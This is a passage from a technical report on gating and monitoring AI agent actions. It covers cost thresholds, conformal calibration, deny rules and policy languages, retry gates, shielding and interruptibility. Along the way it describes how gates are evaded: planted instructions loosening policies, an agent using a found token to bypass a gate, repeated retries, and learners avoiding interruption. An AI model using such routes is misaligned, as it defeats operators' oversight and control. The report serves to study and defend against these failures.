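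$$\text{run if } p < \frac{d_0-r_0}{(d_0-r_0)+(r_1-d_1)}, \qquad \text{block if } p > \frac{b_0-d_0}{(b_0-d_0)+(d_1-b_1)},$$

provided that the costs are ordered sensibly and the first threshold is the lower of the two. Setting $r_0=b_1=0$, $r_1=L$, $b_0=B$, $d_0=c$ and $d_1=c+mL$ gives the formulas for the fallible reviewer.

This version can also handle a reviewer who rejects harmless actions. If the reviewer who catches 89% of harmful actions also rejects 10% of harmless ones, $d_0$ rises from 1 to 2. The probability of harm at which asking the reviewer becomes worthwhile then doubles from 0.011 to 0.022, and the upper threshold falls from 0.43 to 0.40. Credit decisions have the same structure. In a worked example in *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026), a bank rejects an applicant whose probability of being a good borrower is at most 0.286, approves one at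 0.947 or above, and asks for more documents in between.

Derner applies Yao's theory to robots that receive instructions in ordinary language. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the gate decides whether the robot executes it, asks about it or refuses. The penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking about a clear one. Asking about an unsafe one has a penalty of 2, because a person who insists may talk the robot into it. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the probability that it is unsafe is below 1/19 (about 5%), refuses when that probability is above 60%, and asks in between. Raising the penalty for an unsafe execution to 100 makes the robot ask in some cases where it would have executed, but doesn't change when it refuses.

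Derner compared the gate with a prompt that told the model the costs and let it decide, using three small models, each with and without a short reasoning step. On household instructions, the gate's average cost was 0.28 per instruction, against 0.57 for the prompt, and the difference was statistically significant in all six configurations. It was significant in only two of the six with two new kinds of robot, and again in only two on a separate smart-home benchmark. The gate had also learned from 432 labelled household instructions and used eleven model calls per decision, while the prompt had no labelled examples and used one call. The explicit calculation thus clearly helped on the kind of instructions the gate had learned from, but did so much less reliably in other settings.

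### Scores that are not probabilities

The formulas work only if the score is calibrated, so that, for example, about 5% of actions scored 0.05 are harmful. A gate's scores can range from 0 to 1 without being calibrated. If 20% of the actions it scores 0.05 are harmful, a threshold of 0.01 derived from the formulas will be wrong by an unknown amount.

Coarse scores cause a different problem, because a threshold can't separate instructions that have the same score. One way to get a probability from a language model is to ask it the same question ten times and count the answers. In Derner's calibration data, all ten answers agreed on 74% to 98% of the instructions, depending on the configuration. A gate that uses only the vote must treat nearly every "clear" instruction the same way, and one fitted constant determines whether it executes or asks about them all. In two of the six configurations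 it asked about them all, so the robot never carried out a clear instruction. Derner solved this by having the model also rate ambiguity, infeasibility and risk on a graded scale, and combining the ratings with the vote in a logistic regression.

*POLAR* (2026) shows how coarse scores can also make a threshold look more robust than it is. Its score depends on whether the steps in a plan have an inverse, a bounded effect or a compensating action. The 979 plans that it admitted at a threshold of 0.80 had only four different scores: 0.81, 0.855, 0.99 and 1. Raising the threshold to 0.81 would exclude none of them, but raising it slightly further would exclude 105. The threshold would therefore look stable in a test that varied it by less than 0.01.

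No threshold works well if the underlying score does not separate harmful actions from harmless ones. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested guardrails that flag an action when outside content appears to have influenced it. With the threshold set so that no harmless action in the test was flagged, the guardrail missed 75% of unauthorized actions on a Llama model and 62.5% on a Gemma model. Lowering the threshold caught more of them but also flagged authorized actions. In such cases, designers need a better score, such as one that accounts for what the user asked for.

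### Calibrating a threshold on safe runs

Some designers set the threshold without using probabilities. They decide how often the gate may interrupt safe work, then find the threshold that produces that rate on recorded runs. The usual method is split-conformal calibration, where "split" means that the threshold is set on different runs from those used to train the scorer. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method.

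They take $n$ safe runs, record the highest score that each run reached at any step, and sort these maxima from smallest to largest. If $\alpha$ is the share of safe runs that the gate may interrupt, the threshold is the $k$th smallest maximum, where

$$k = \min\big(\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,\; n\big).$$

With 99 safe runs and a target of 5%, $k$ is $100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest maximum. If a new safe run comes from the same source as the other 99, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5%. The calculation uses each run's maximum because a session with fifty steps has fifty chances to set off a false alarm.

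The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the designer might have collected. For any particular set, the true rate will usually be between about 2% and 10%. Even the average is guaranteed only with at least 19 safe runs for a target of 5%, or 99 for a target of 1%. With fewer, the formula returns the largest maximum, whose false-alarm rate may be above the target.

The method needs no calibrated probabilities, since only the order of the scores matters, but it controls only false positives. A gate that scored actions at random would meet its 5% target and catch almost no harmful actions. The formula also omits $L$, so two operators with the same scorer and the same safe runs will get the same threshold if they both choose 5%, even if one is guarding a production database and the other a scratch folder. Operators therefore have to account for the stakes when they choose $\alpha$.

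The guarantee's most important assumption is that future runs resemble the calibration runs. A coding agent that moves from small web projects to a bank's systems will handle different files and commands, and its safe runs may score consistently higher. Dhodapkar and Pishori observed the same problem between types of task. A monitor calibrated on communication tasks would flag too much system administration, while one calibrated on system administration would miss violations in communication. They therefore allow a separate threshold for each category. This helps only when the operator knows which category a session belongs to and has enough safe runs from each.

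### DreamGuard

DreamGuard is a good test of this assumption because Lin and colleagues calibrated its thresholds on one benchmark and used the same thresholds on three others. It computes two risk scores before each action. The immediate-hazard score estimates whether the action would cause harm now. The prefix-risk score covers accumulated risk by estimating whether the session is heading towards harm.

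Both scores come from a small recurrent network that keeps a fixed-size summary of the session. A frozen language model turns the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. The network uses these to predict its own summary after the action, and both scores depend on that prediction. In training, the target for the immediate-hazard score was 1 at the harmful step and 0 elsewhere. The prefix-risk target also covered the run-up to the harm. It was 1 at the harmful step and the step before, about 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 earlier.

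Because early signs of trouble are weak, DreamGuard smooths the prefix-risk score in two ways: with a running average that gradually forgets old steps, and with a plain average over the last few steps. It then combines the immediate-hazard score with these two averages in a "noisy-or" formula. With weights $w_i$ and scores $p_i$, and each product $w_i p_i$ kept between 0 and 1, the fused score is

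$$S = 1 - \prod_i (1 - w_i p_i).$$

If all the weights are 1 and the three scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, then $S = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.6$, or about 0.62. Several weak signals can therefore produce a strong one. The decision rule is

$$\begin{cases}\text{block} & \text{if the immediate-hazard score} \ge \lambda_{\text{block}}\\ \text{hold} & \text{otherwise, if } S \ge \lambda_{\text{hold}}\\ \text{pass} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

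The conformal procedure sets both thresholds, with a stricter limit on false alarms for blocking than for holding. A hold interrupts the action and triggers a "conservative intervention", such as slow review or human approval. In the published procedure, however, the gate stops at the first hold or block, and the evaluation counts both as interventions. The results therefore measure how well DreamGuard detects trouble, but do not show whether holding works better than blocking.

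Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated it on SafetyDrift, Dhodapkar and Pishori's collection of runs. The other three benchmarks mostly test attacks, such as instructions planted in material the agent reads.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (used for calibration) | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
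| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

DreamGuard's false-positive rate on AgentDojo is about eight times its rate on SafetyDrift, with the same scorer and thresholds. A rival guard, AgentDoG-1.5, flagged almost the same share of unsafe AgentDojo runs as DreamGuard (76.6%) and wrongly flagged only 19.6% of the safe ones. DreamGuard did better on the other two benchmarks. It averaged 25 milliseconds per call, while a guard that queries a large language model at every step took five to seven seconds.

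The 3.7% is uncertain because it seems to come from a small test set. Lin and colleagues do not state the size of the SafetyDrift test set, but every false-positive rate they report on it, for DreamGuard and its rivals, is a multiple of 1/27. This suggests that the set had 27 safe runs and that DreamGuard raised one false alarm. However, they also report a variation of only 0.2 percentage points between repeated trainings, which doesn't fit such a small set, since one more false alarm would add 3.7 points. If the count was one in 27, the true rate could be from 0.1% to 19%. The 95% interval for Dhodapkar and Pishori's own monitor is 5% to 27%, so it isn't clear that DreamGuard raises fewer false alarms even on this benchmark.

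The "unsafe runs flagged" column can also overstate how often harm is prevented, because it counts interventions at any point in the run, including after the harm. This makes little difference on SafetyDrift, where DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful step in 96.3% of unsafe runs, by 3.63 steps on average. On ASSE-Security, it intervened before that step in 34.8% of unsafe runs. Some of the remaining interventions came at the harmful step itself, which is still in time for a gate that acts before execution, but the published figures don't separate these from the late ones.

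One published example also raises doubts about the labels. An agent assigned to patch a vulnerable software package read the package list, a security report and the deployment settings, while the fused score rose to 0.341 and then fell to 0.007. When the agent tried to fetch a page from the public index of Python packages, the score jumped to 0.921 and DreamGuard held the request. The benchmark labels this request as the harmful step, although looking up a package there is an ordinary part of the task. A scorer trained on such labels may learn to stop network requests that follow reads of sensitive data, whether or not the requests leak anything.

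On ASSE-Security, DreamGuard flagged only 37.5% of unsafe runs without its immediate-hazard score. Without its prefix-risk score, which measures accumulated risk, it flagged 83.4%, more than the full version, but its false-positive rate rose from 9.8% to 24.9%. In these tests, the prefix-risk score therefore mainly reduced false positives, although it also produced earlier warnings.

Lin and colleagues also tested DreamGuard on a working GPT-5.1 agent in 100 ASSE-Security cases, 48 unsafe and 52 benign. Without a guard, 9 of the unsafe cases ended safely and the agent completed 49 of the benign ones. With DreamGuard, 35 unsafe cases ended safely and the agent completed 47 benign ones. With the next-best guard, the figures were 32 and 47.

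For this test they set $\alpha$ to 0.6. That nominally allows the gate to interrupt 60% of safe runs like those in the calibration set, yet the agent completed only two fewer benign tasks than it did without a guard. Once the setting has changed, $\alpha$ still controls how strict the gate is, but it no longer guarantees a limit on how often the gate interrupts safe runs. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating on data from the new setting, which for the coding agent would mean recording a few hundred of the developer's own safe sessions.

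Derner's results allow a rough comparison between the two approaches, because one of the baselines was a conformal rule fitted to the same household data. On household instructions, the cost-based gate had a lower average cost per instruction, 0.28 against 0.40 for the conformal rule. With the new robots the averages were 0.052 and 0.053, and on the smart-home benchmark the conformal rule's average was slightly lower, but none of the differences outside the household was statistically significant. The cost calculation therefore helps a designer who has good data from the actual setting, but without such data the simpler conformal rule may do about as well.

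### Losses too rare to estimate

Setting these thresholds requires estimates of $p$ and $L$, which may be impossible to get for the losses that matter most. If the loss from a disaster is a million times the loss from asking a question, the lower threshold is one in a million. To show by testing that a class of actions is that safe, an operator would need about three million of them without a disaster. Derner's gate executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in its tests, which shows with 95% confidence only that the rate of unsafe executions is below 2.1%.

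The size of the loss is just as hard to estimate. Imagine that a wrongly deleted database usually costs \$1,000 to restore, but that one time in a thousand the backups are gone too and the loss is \$10 million. The average loss is about \$11,000, yet a company that had recorded 100 such accidents would probably have seen none of the large losses, so it would estimate \$1,000 and set its threshold eleven times too high. On this view, the formulas give false precision, and it is more honest to use a plain rule such as "never delete production data without approval".

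A rule also implies a trade-off, but doesn't state it. Horvitz said that thresholds chosen directly by designers or users imply a deeper expected-utility model. The implied losses and benefits can be calculated from the thresholds. With a perfect reviewer, a run threshold $t_1$ implies a loss of $c/t_1$, and a block threshold $t_2$ implies a benefit of $c/(1-t_2)$. The gate sketched at the start of this report had thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9. If its score is a probability, these thresholds imply that losing the production data is about 3.3 times as bad as asking the developer a question, and that blocking a harmless clean-up is ten times as bad. Nobody would defend these values, but nobody has to when the settings file shows only the thresholds.

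An agent without a gate still makes this trade-off, but no operator has chosen how much each error counts. *OverAct* (2026) models an agent as using a tool when the probability that the tool is needed exceeds a threshold. When leaving out a needed tool seems worse than using an unnecessary one, the threshold is low, and the agent uses tools it is unlikely to need.

This reply shows that the trade-off is unavoidable, but it does not supply the missing numbers. The formulas can, however, show how much those numbers matter. Often they matter little, as in the database example, where a tenfold error in $L$ left the decision unchanged. If the decision does change within a quantity's plausible range, the operator at least knows to investigate that quantity.

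A gate can also combine the two, using the cost calculation for ordinary actions and a fixed limit for those whose worst case nobody can bound. Derner tried a version of this, adding a cap that forbade execution above a certain probability of danger, whatever the other costs. In cross-validation, the cap raised the average cost only from 0.251 to 0.252. Such a cap may therefore add protection with little effect on average cost, although the test had so few unsafe executions that it could hardly have shown a benefit.

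For very large losses, the formulas come close to a fixed rule. If $L$ rises from 100 to one million, with $B=10$, $c=1$ and a reviewer who catches 89% of harmful actions, the gate should run an action without review only if the probability of harm is below about one in 900,000, and should block it if the probability is above about one in 12,000. The upper threshold was 0.43 when the loss was 100. It falls this far because the reviewer still misses 11% of harmful actions, and 11% of a loss this large is more than any clean-up is worth. If the developer can't verify where the address points, and the production data has no backup, a one-in-a-thousand chance of deleting the data is enough to justify a hard block.

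## Hard blocks

A hard block stops a proposed action from running, whether or not the AI system cooperates. For example, if every command to a database must pass through the gate, and the gate blocks a delete command, that command never reaches the database. But the gate blocks only actions it classifies as dangerous, and blocking an action can itself cause harm.

### What a halting monitor can enforce

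Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and can only halt the program before a step that would break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something must never happen. It cannot enforce a requirement that something eventually happen.

Let $G$ be the set of acceptable executions, $\sigma$ an execution, $\sigma_{1..i}$ its first $i$ steps and $\tau$ any continuation. A rule is a safety property if

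$$\sigma \notin G \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\, \forall \tau:\;\, \sigma_{1..i}\,\tau \notin G.$$

Under some rules, every unacceptable execution has a point after which nothing can make it acceptable again. "Never delete production records" is such a rule, because no later step can make a session acceptable once the agent has deleted the records. "Tell the developer when the clean-up is finished" is a duty that the agent can always still fulfil at the next step, so a monitor can never establish that the agent has failed. Halting the agent would only prevent it from sending the message.

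A monitor that enforces rules by halting a program can enforce only safety properties. It has access to the steps so far but not to future ones, so it must halt a session before any unacceptable stage, even if a later step would put things right, because the program might stop at that stage. The monitor must also detect each violation after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets both conditions is a safety property, but some safety properties cannot be enforced this way. For example, no monitor can enforce "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the database" by halting the program, because time keeps passing after the program halts.

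A monitor of this kind can keep track of what a program has already done. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states to enforce this, "no file read" and "file read". Errico's agent, which reads customer records and then sends an email, would break the same rule. A hard block can therefore deal with accumulated risk if someone has described the dangerous sequence beforehand. But the description has to be complete. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and that the rule's definition of "send" has to include them all.

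A monitor that blocks more than a rule requires still enforces the rule. One that blocks everything satisfies every safety property but makes the agent useless. Judging a gate therefore requires knowing how much harmless work it stops, as well as whether it guarantees safety.

### An agent stopped halfway through a transfer

Suppose an agent tries to move \$500 between two accounts with two tool calls, a debit and then a credit. The gate allows the debit but blocks the credit because it would exceed an hourly limit on payments, then ends the session. The gate has enforced its rule correctly, but the \$500 has left one account without reaching the other.

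A monitor that can only halt the agent cannot enforce a rule such as "every debit has a matching credit", because the rule requires an action. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied a stronger monitor, the edit automaton, which can also suppress actions and insert new ones, and so can replace one action with another. Such a monitor would hold the debit back and report to the agent that it had succeeded. When the agent then requests the credit, the monitor releases both. If the agent never requests the credit, neither action runs. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

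Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce a class of rules that they call infinite renewal properties. Under such a rule, an endless execution $\sigma$ is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are:

$$\sigma \in G \iff \{\sigma' \preceq \sigma : \sigma' \in G\} \text{ is infinite.}$$

A series of transfers fits this definition because the accounts balance again after every credit. The temporary imbalance between a debit and its credit puts the rule outside Schneider's class. The proof also requires that the monitor can compute whether a finite beginning is acceptable, and that doing nothing is acceptable.

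In practice, the monitor often cannot simulate an action while holding it back. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it cannot simulate sending an email and then wait for the reply, because the email has to leave the system before anyone can answer it. If the agent needs the bank's confirmation number for the debit before it can request the credit, the gate would have to invent one. The model also leaves out failures, such as the bank rejecting the credit after the gate has released the debit. For transfers, a better design is a single tool that performs the debit and credit as one transaction, so that a gate cannot stop the agent between them.

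The same problem can arise in a database clean-up. Suppose the coding agent puts the website into maintenance mode, then proposes the deletion, intending to bring the site back online afterwards. If the gate blocks the deletion and ends the session, it saves the records but leaves the site offline.

### Deny rules and policy languages

The simplest hard block is a deny rule, which lists forbidden commands or patterns. Policy languages add conditions on a tool call's arguments and a choice of responses. In both cases, ordinary software outside the model checks the proposed call against the rules.

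*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), by some of the researchers who built ProbGuard, uses rules with three parts. A trigger names the event that activates the rule, such as a proposed money transfer. A check states a condition, for instance that the recipient is not a family member. If the condition is met, the enforcement part stops the agent, asks the user, runs a predefined action, or has the model reconsider.

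To test the language on a coding agent, the researchers wrote 25 rules by hand, one for each type of risk in a benchmark of 750 risky instructions. According to their counts, the agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts (79%). The paper's summary reports over 90%, which matches the counts (333 of 364) if one excludes two types of risk in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw the instruction asked for. The rule for another type, side-channel vulnerabilities, flagged only 3 of 25 attempts. When the researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs, they judged 58 harmless, so about one flag in six was a false positive, even though every instruction was meant to be risky.

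Rules worked better in a simulated household, where there are fewer ways to do harm. Without them, the robot carried out 78.57% of the hazardous instructions in the worst of the ten categories. With them, it carried out none in any category, but its completion of safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto things listed as allowed to get wet, prevented 96 of the 250 risky cases. Checking the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

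Writing rules by hand takes work, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. They report that its household rules had 95.56% precision but 70.96% recall, so they were usually right when they stopped something but missed about three in ten risky cases. Some rules were too narrow, such as one for coding agents that protected only the configuration files that had appeared in its examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring, including onto houseplants. A rule for a self-driving car made it brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the handwritten rule adjusted the car's following and overtaking distances.

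AgentSpec lets an action run unless a rule forbids it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead blocks a tool call unless a rule allows it, and checks the rules that forbid calls first. For the coding agent, a policy might forbid deletions at the known production address and allow them at the address of the test copy. If the settings file contains a third, unlisted address, the gate blocks the command, while a plain deny list would let it through. But the gate checks only the address as written, so if a colleague has redirected the test address to the production server, the deletion still runs.

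In Progent, a language model writes a policy for each task and proposes updates as the agent learns more. This creates a new weakness, because text that an attacker has planted in an email or web page could persuade the model to loosen the policy. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, therefore compares the old policy $P$ with the proposed policy $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that $P$ allows, the update takes effect automatically only when

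$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any other update needs approval. The permissions can therefore shrink automatically but can't grow without approval, even if the attacker has fooled the model that writes the policy. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, 6% of updates needed approval.

Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 1.0% when it was in place. On Agent Security Bench, the success rate was 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it. Agents completed about as many tasks as before on both benchmarks. In these tests, the gate approved every policy update to simulate a careless user. Without updates, the initial policy reduced the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%, and human review brought it to zero. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on Agent Security Bench involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

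These figures measure resistance to attackers and are a poor guide to accidents like the one with the delete command. The developer asked for a deletion, so a policy based on the task has to allow deletions somewhere, and it may allow them in the wrong place. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires. The gate does not block those attacks, and it does not block honest mistakes made within the same permissions.

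*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and people make mistakes when they write them. The paper adds that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. The solver deals with the second problem as long as somebody refuses the bad updates, but it can't detect mistakes in the original policy because it compares one policy with another and has no information about what the developer wanted.

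### Running the gate outside the agent's process

Schneider's result assumes that the program cannot alter the monitor and that the monitor receives a correct record of every step. A gate that runs as a library inside the agent's process may violate the first assumption, because it shares memory, files and credentials with the code it is supposed to control. Anything that gains control of that process can change or skip the gate.

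The alternative is to run the gate as a separate process, under an account whose files the agent cannot modify. The gate holds the database password, and the agent can only send it requests. If the gate crashes, the deletion doesn't run, because nothing else can reach the database.

A separate gate is of little use if the agent can bypass it. The PocketOS agent called the cloud provider directly with a token it had found, so a separate gate in front of the database tool would not have intercepted the call. The operator also has to keep such credentials out of the agent's reach and route the agent's network traffic through the gate.

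Progent shows how these requirements can conflict. Developers can install it as a library inside the agent or as a proxy, a separate server between the agent and its tools. The proxy requires no changes to the agent's code, but only the library can check built-in tools that never contact an outside server. In Anderson's terms, the proxy is easier to make tamper-proof and the library is easier to invoke every time. An operator who wants both properties could disable the built-in tools, or put the whole agent in a sandbox and place the gate at the sandbox's only exit.

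*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies Anderson's three criteria to tool calls. Its gate checks every call without using a model and computes each decision from a single string, so anyone can replay past decisions from the log. The function is small enough to verify easily. But facts missing from the string, such as which server an address currently leads to, cannot affect the decision.

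### What happens after a block

After blocking an action, a gate can end the episode, let the agent try again, or run something safer instead. Schneider found that letting a monitor notify the program of the error instead of halting it does not change which rules the monitor can enforce. So a gate that allows retries protects the production database as well as one that ends the episode, if it checks every new attempt against an exact rule.

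This changes when the gate makes mistakes. Suppose it misses 10% of harmful proposals, its errors are independent, and the agent keeps proposing harmful actions until one gets through. The chance of harm is 10% with one proposal and $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%, with three. A capable agent may also seek another route to the blocked goal. But retrying gives a well-behaved agent the chance to bring the website back online, and it makes false positives less harmful, because the agent can often finish the task another way.

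Designers therefore usually limit the number of retries. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guardrail passes a call, blocks it, or returns corrective feedback, such as the name of a missing argument. If the agent uses up its retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history. (Auto mode in Anthropic's coding agent, which the section on slower reasoning covers, also limits repeated denials.)

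The message sent with a refusal affects what the agent tries next. Progent's default message gives the reason, suggests other tools or arguments, and repeats the user's task. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a policy checker built on the proof language Lean, returns the rules the call broke and a hint in plain words, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

*LEANGUARD* also includes a search for a permitted replacement. If an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the search can reduce the amount to 40, provided the task allows a smaller payment. A part payment towards a fixed bill may be worse than none. So far the search has run only on replayed denials, and the working gate doesn't use it. For the delete command, a sensible substitute would be to list the rows it would have removed, which gives the developer some of what they wanted and cannot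 destroy anything.

### OSGuard

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested a retry gate on agents that operate a desktop computer. Before each action, a guardrail language model receives the user's instruction, a screenshot with a structured description of the screen, and the proposed action. The model labels the action "allowed" if it is a suitable next step, "unrelated" if it doesn't serve the task but does no harm, and "unsafe" if it could have serious effects beyond what the task requires, such as changing the wrong file or exposing data.

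An allowed action runs. For the other two verdicts, the guardrail blocks the action and returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes a new action from the same state. It gets at most two retries. If the guardrail rejects all three proposals, the episode ends and counts as a failure.

The first test used 324 single actions that people had labelled as allowed (80), unrelated (116) or unsafe (128). Gemini 3 Pro Preview classified 79.9% of them correctly, GPT 5.1 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.2%. Some of Gemini's errors make no practical difference, because the guardrail blocks both unrelated and unsafe actions. Gemini's published precision and F1 scores imply that it would have let through roughly one in ten of the actions it should have blocked, and blocked about one in 25 of those it should have allowed.

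For the second test, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan built 45 complete tasks. They took tasks the agent could already do and added something to the computer that the agent had to leave alone. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also contains other history. Deleting everything fulfils the request but destroys data the user wanted to keep. Every task can be completed safely, and a program checks the final state of the computer for both success and damage.

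| Outcome of 45 tasks | No guardrail | With Gemini as guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Completed with damage | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Ended after failed retries | – | 2 (4.4%) |

The guardrail turned one damaging run into a safe success and halted another damaging run, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it. Two fewer damaging runs out of 17 could easily be chance. Only one run shows the benefit of retrying, since a gate that stops the run when it blocks an action would have ended it at the first block.

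The weak result probably comes from the kind of action involved. Gemini was right on only half of the 58 labelled actions from these modified tasks, compared with all of the ordinary task steps. The user asked to clear the history, and "clear everything" is unsafe only because of what else the browser holds. The delete command is similar, so a developer can infer little about how a guardrail would handle it from the guardrail's accuracy on obviously bad actions. The section on measurement covers how to evaluate stopping and retry gates more generally.

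### Shielding

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions and rewarding good outcomes. Because this trial and error can be dangerous, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) proposes a gate, called a shield, that operates during and after training. The shield's designer supplies a safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action.

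From these, an algorithm computes the states from which the system can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. It starts with $W_0$, all states that do not already violate the rule, and repeatedly removes states from which no action is sure to stay inside the set:

$$W_{k+1} = \{s \in W_k : \text{some action leads only to states in } W_k\}.$$

When no more states can be removed, the remaining set is $W$, and an action is safe if it can lead only to states in $W$. For example, a robot might use one unit of battery per metre and be required never to run flat away from its charger. If it is four metres from the charger with five units left, the shield blocks another step away, because the robot would then be five metres out with four units. It could still move, but it could not get back.

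Shielding avoids the problem of the halted transfer by refusing the debit at the start unless the credit is certain to be possible afterwards. Since every state in $W$ has at least one safe action, the system never reaches a state where the shield must block every action. The drawback is that the shield is cautious. If the bank might reject any credit under the model, the shield will never allow a debit.

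A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. If it acts before, it computes the safe actions and lets the learner choose among them. If it acts after, it checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement suits almost any learning system, because the learner doesn't have to accept a list of options that changes at every step.

Gates for language-model agents have counterparts to both. One defence that Shi and colleagues compared with Progent removes every tool the task doesn't seem to need before the agent starts. Agents using it were less secure and completed fewer tasks than those using Progent, because it can only allow or remove a whole tool and can't tell a good use from a bad one. AgentSpec's predefined actions and LEANGUARD's replacements correct a proposal after the agent has made it. None of these gates offers a shield's guarantee,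 which would require a model of everything a shell command or web request might lead to.

### What blocking does to a system that is still learning

A system that learns from experience can also learn from being blocked. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked when a learner will end up behaving as if it had never been interrupted. Their example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or do more valuable work outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot and carries it in. The robot might learn from this to stay indoors even on dry days.

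Whether it does so depends on the learning rule. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. After an action that brings a reward $r$ and leads to the state $s'$, they move the estimate towards different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a').$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount on future rewards and $a'$ is the next action taken, even if a person imposes it. Suppose, with invented numbers and no discount, that outdoor work is worth 10, indoor work is worth 6, and a person interrupts half of the trips outside, making the interrupted trips worth 0. Q-learning values going outside at 10, the value of the best action available there, so the robot still prefers to go out. Sarsa averages the interrupted and uninterrupted trips to get 5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

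Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning has this immunity in any finite environment, provided that the interruptions still allow enough exploration. Sarsa does not have it by default, but gains it with a small change that makes the update use the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

Q-learning is unaffected by blocks only if the training data attributes each outcome to the action that ran, not to the one the gate refused. In the example, the robot's data records that it was carried indoors, so its estimate for outdoor work stays at 10. But a retry gate for a language-model agent typically returns an error message as the result of the proposed call. If a Q-learner received blocks in this form, it would record that half its attempts at outdoor work had earned nothing. Its estimate for that work would fall to 5, and it would stay indoors, as Sarsa does.

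It is also debatable whether an operator should want this immunity. If a person stops a robot because of the rain, the robot should not learn that outdoor work is bad, but if a gate stops an agent from deleting production data, the agent should learn not to propose the deletion. An agent that learns as though the gate did not exist will keep proposing it and will need the gate for as long as it operates. An agent that learns from blocks may come to need the gate less, but it may instead learn to cause the same harm in ways the gate doesn't block.

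Training a system behind a shield can leave it unsafe if someone later removes the shield. A learner that chooses only from a list of safe actions never finds out what the unsafe ones lead to. Suppose that all its value estimates start at zero and every safe step earns a reward of −1. The estimates for safe actions fall below zero, while those for unsafe actions stay at zero because the learner never tries them. Without the shield, it would choose an unsafe action at once, because those actions have the highest estimates.

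Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to train a learner with a shield that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. The trainer can credit the unsafe action with the reward of its safe replacement, but the learner then has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action, so the shield has to remain after training. The trainer can instead penalise the unsafe action, which teaches the learner to avoid it without any real accident. The shield may then be unnecessary in situations that came up during training, but penalising the action gives no guarantee for new ones.

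The tests of AgentSpec, Progent and OSGuard did not train an agent behind the gate, so they cannot show how a language model would behave after such training. An operator who trains an agent this way should count the harmful actions it proposes as well as those that run, because a reliable gate keeps the number that run at zero whether or not the agent has learned anything.

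## Trying an action in simulation first

A hard block stops the delete command without showing whether it was dangerous. Simulated mode can show this by running the command only on a copy or model of the world. If the trial's list of deleted records includes paying customers, the command's address pointed to production.

### Setting the limits of a trial

The operator first has to decide which parts of the system to copy. Running the command on a copy of the database shows which rows it removes, but not that an invoicing program reads those rows every night. The trial therefore finds no problem, and the invoices fail the night after the command runs on the real database. Copying the invoicing program too would reveal the problem, but the simulation could then send invoices to real people.

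A trial also needs a limit on steps and time. The delete command is a single step and may finish in seconds once the copy exists, though copying a large database can take hours. The trial would have to continue through the nightly run to find the failed invoices. If it reaches its limit before then, the gate should fall back on the action's earlier risk score. If the gate counted unfinished trials as clean, the largest operations would get the least scrutiny.

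The trial must also have no connection to the mail server, the payment provider, the cloud provider or the production database. Each missing connection makes the trial less realistic, because a command that needs a reply from one of these systems will either fail or receive an invented one.

Finally, someone or something must decide whether to run the action on the real system. The gate can apply fixed conditions, such as requiring that the database has the test copy's name and that no deleted row belongs to a paying customer. Or the developer can read the list of deleted rows and decide. If the operator instead gives the result to the agent as advice, there is no longer an execution gate, because the model that proposed the deletion also makes the final decision.

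### Four kinds of trial

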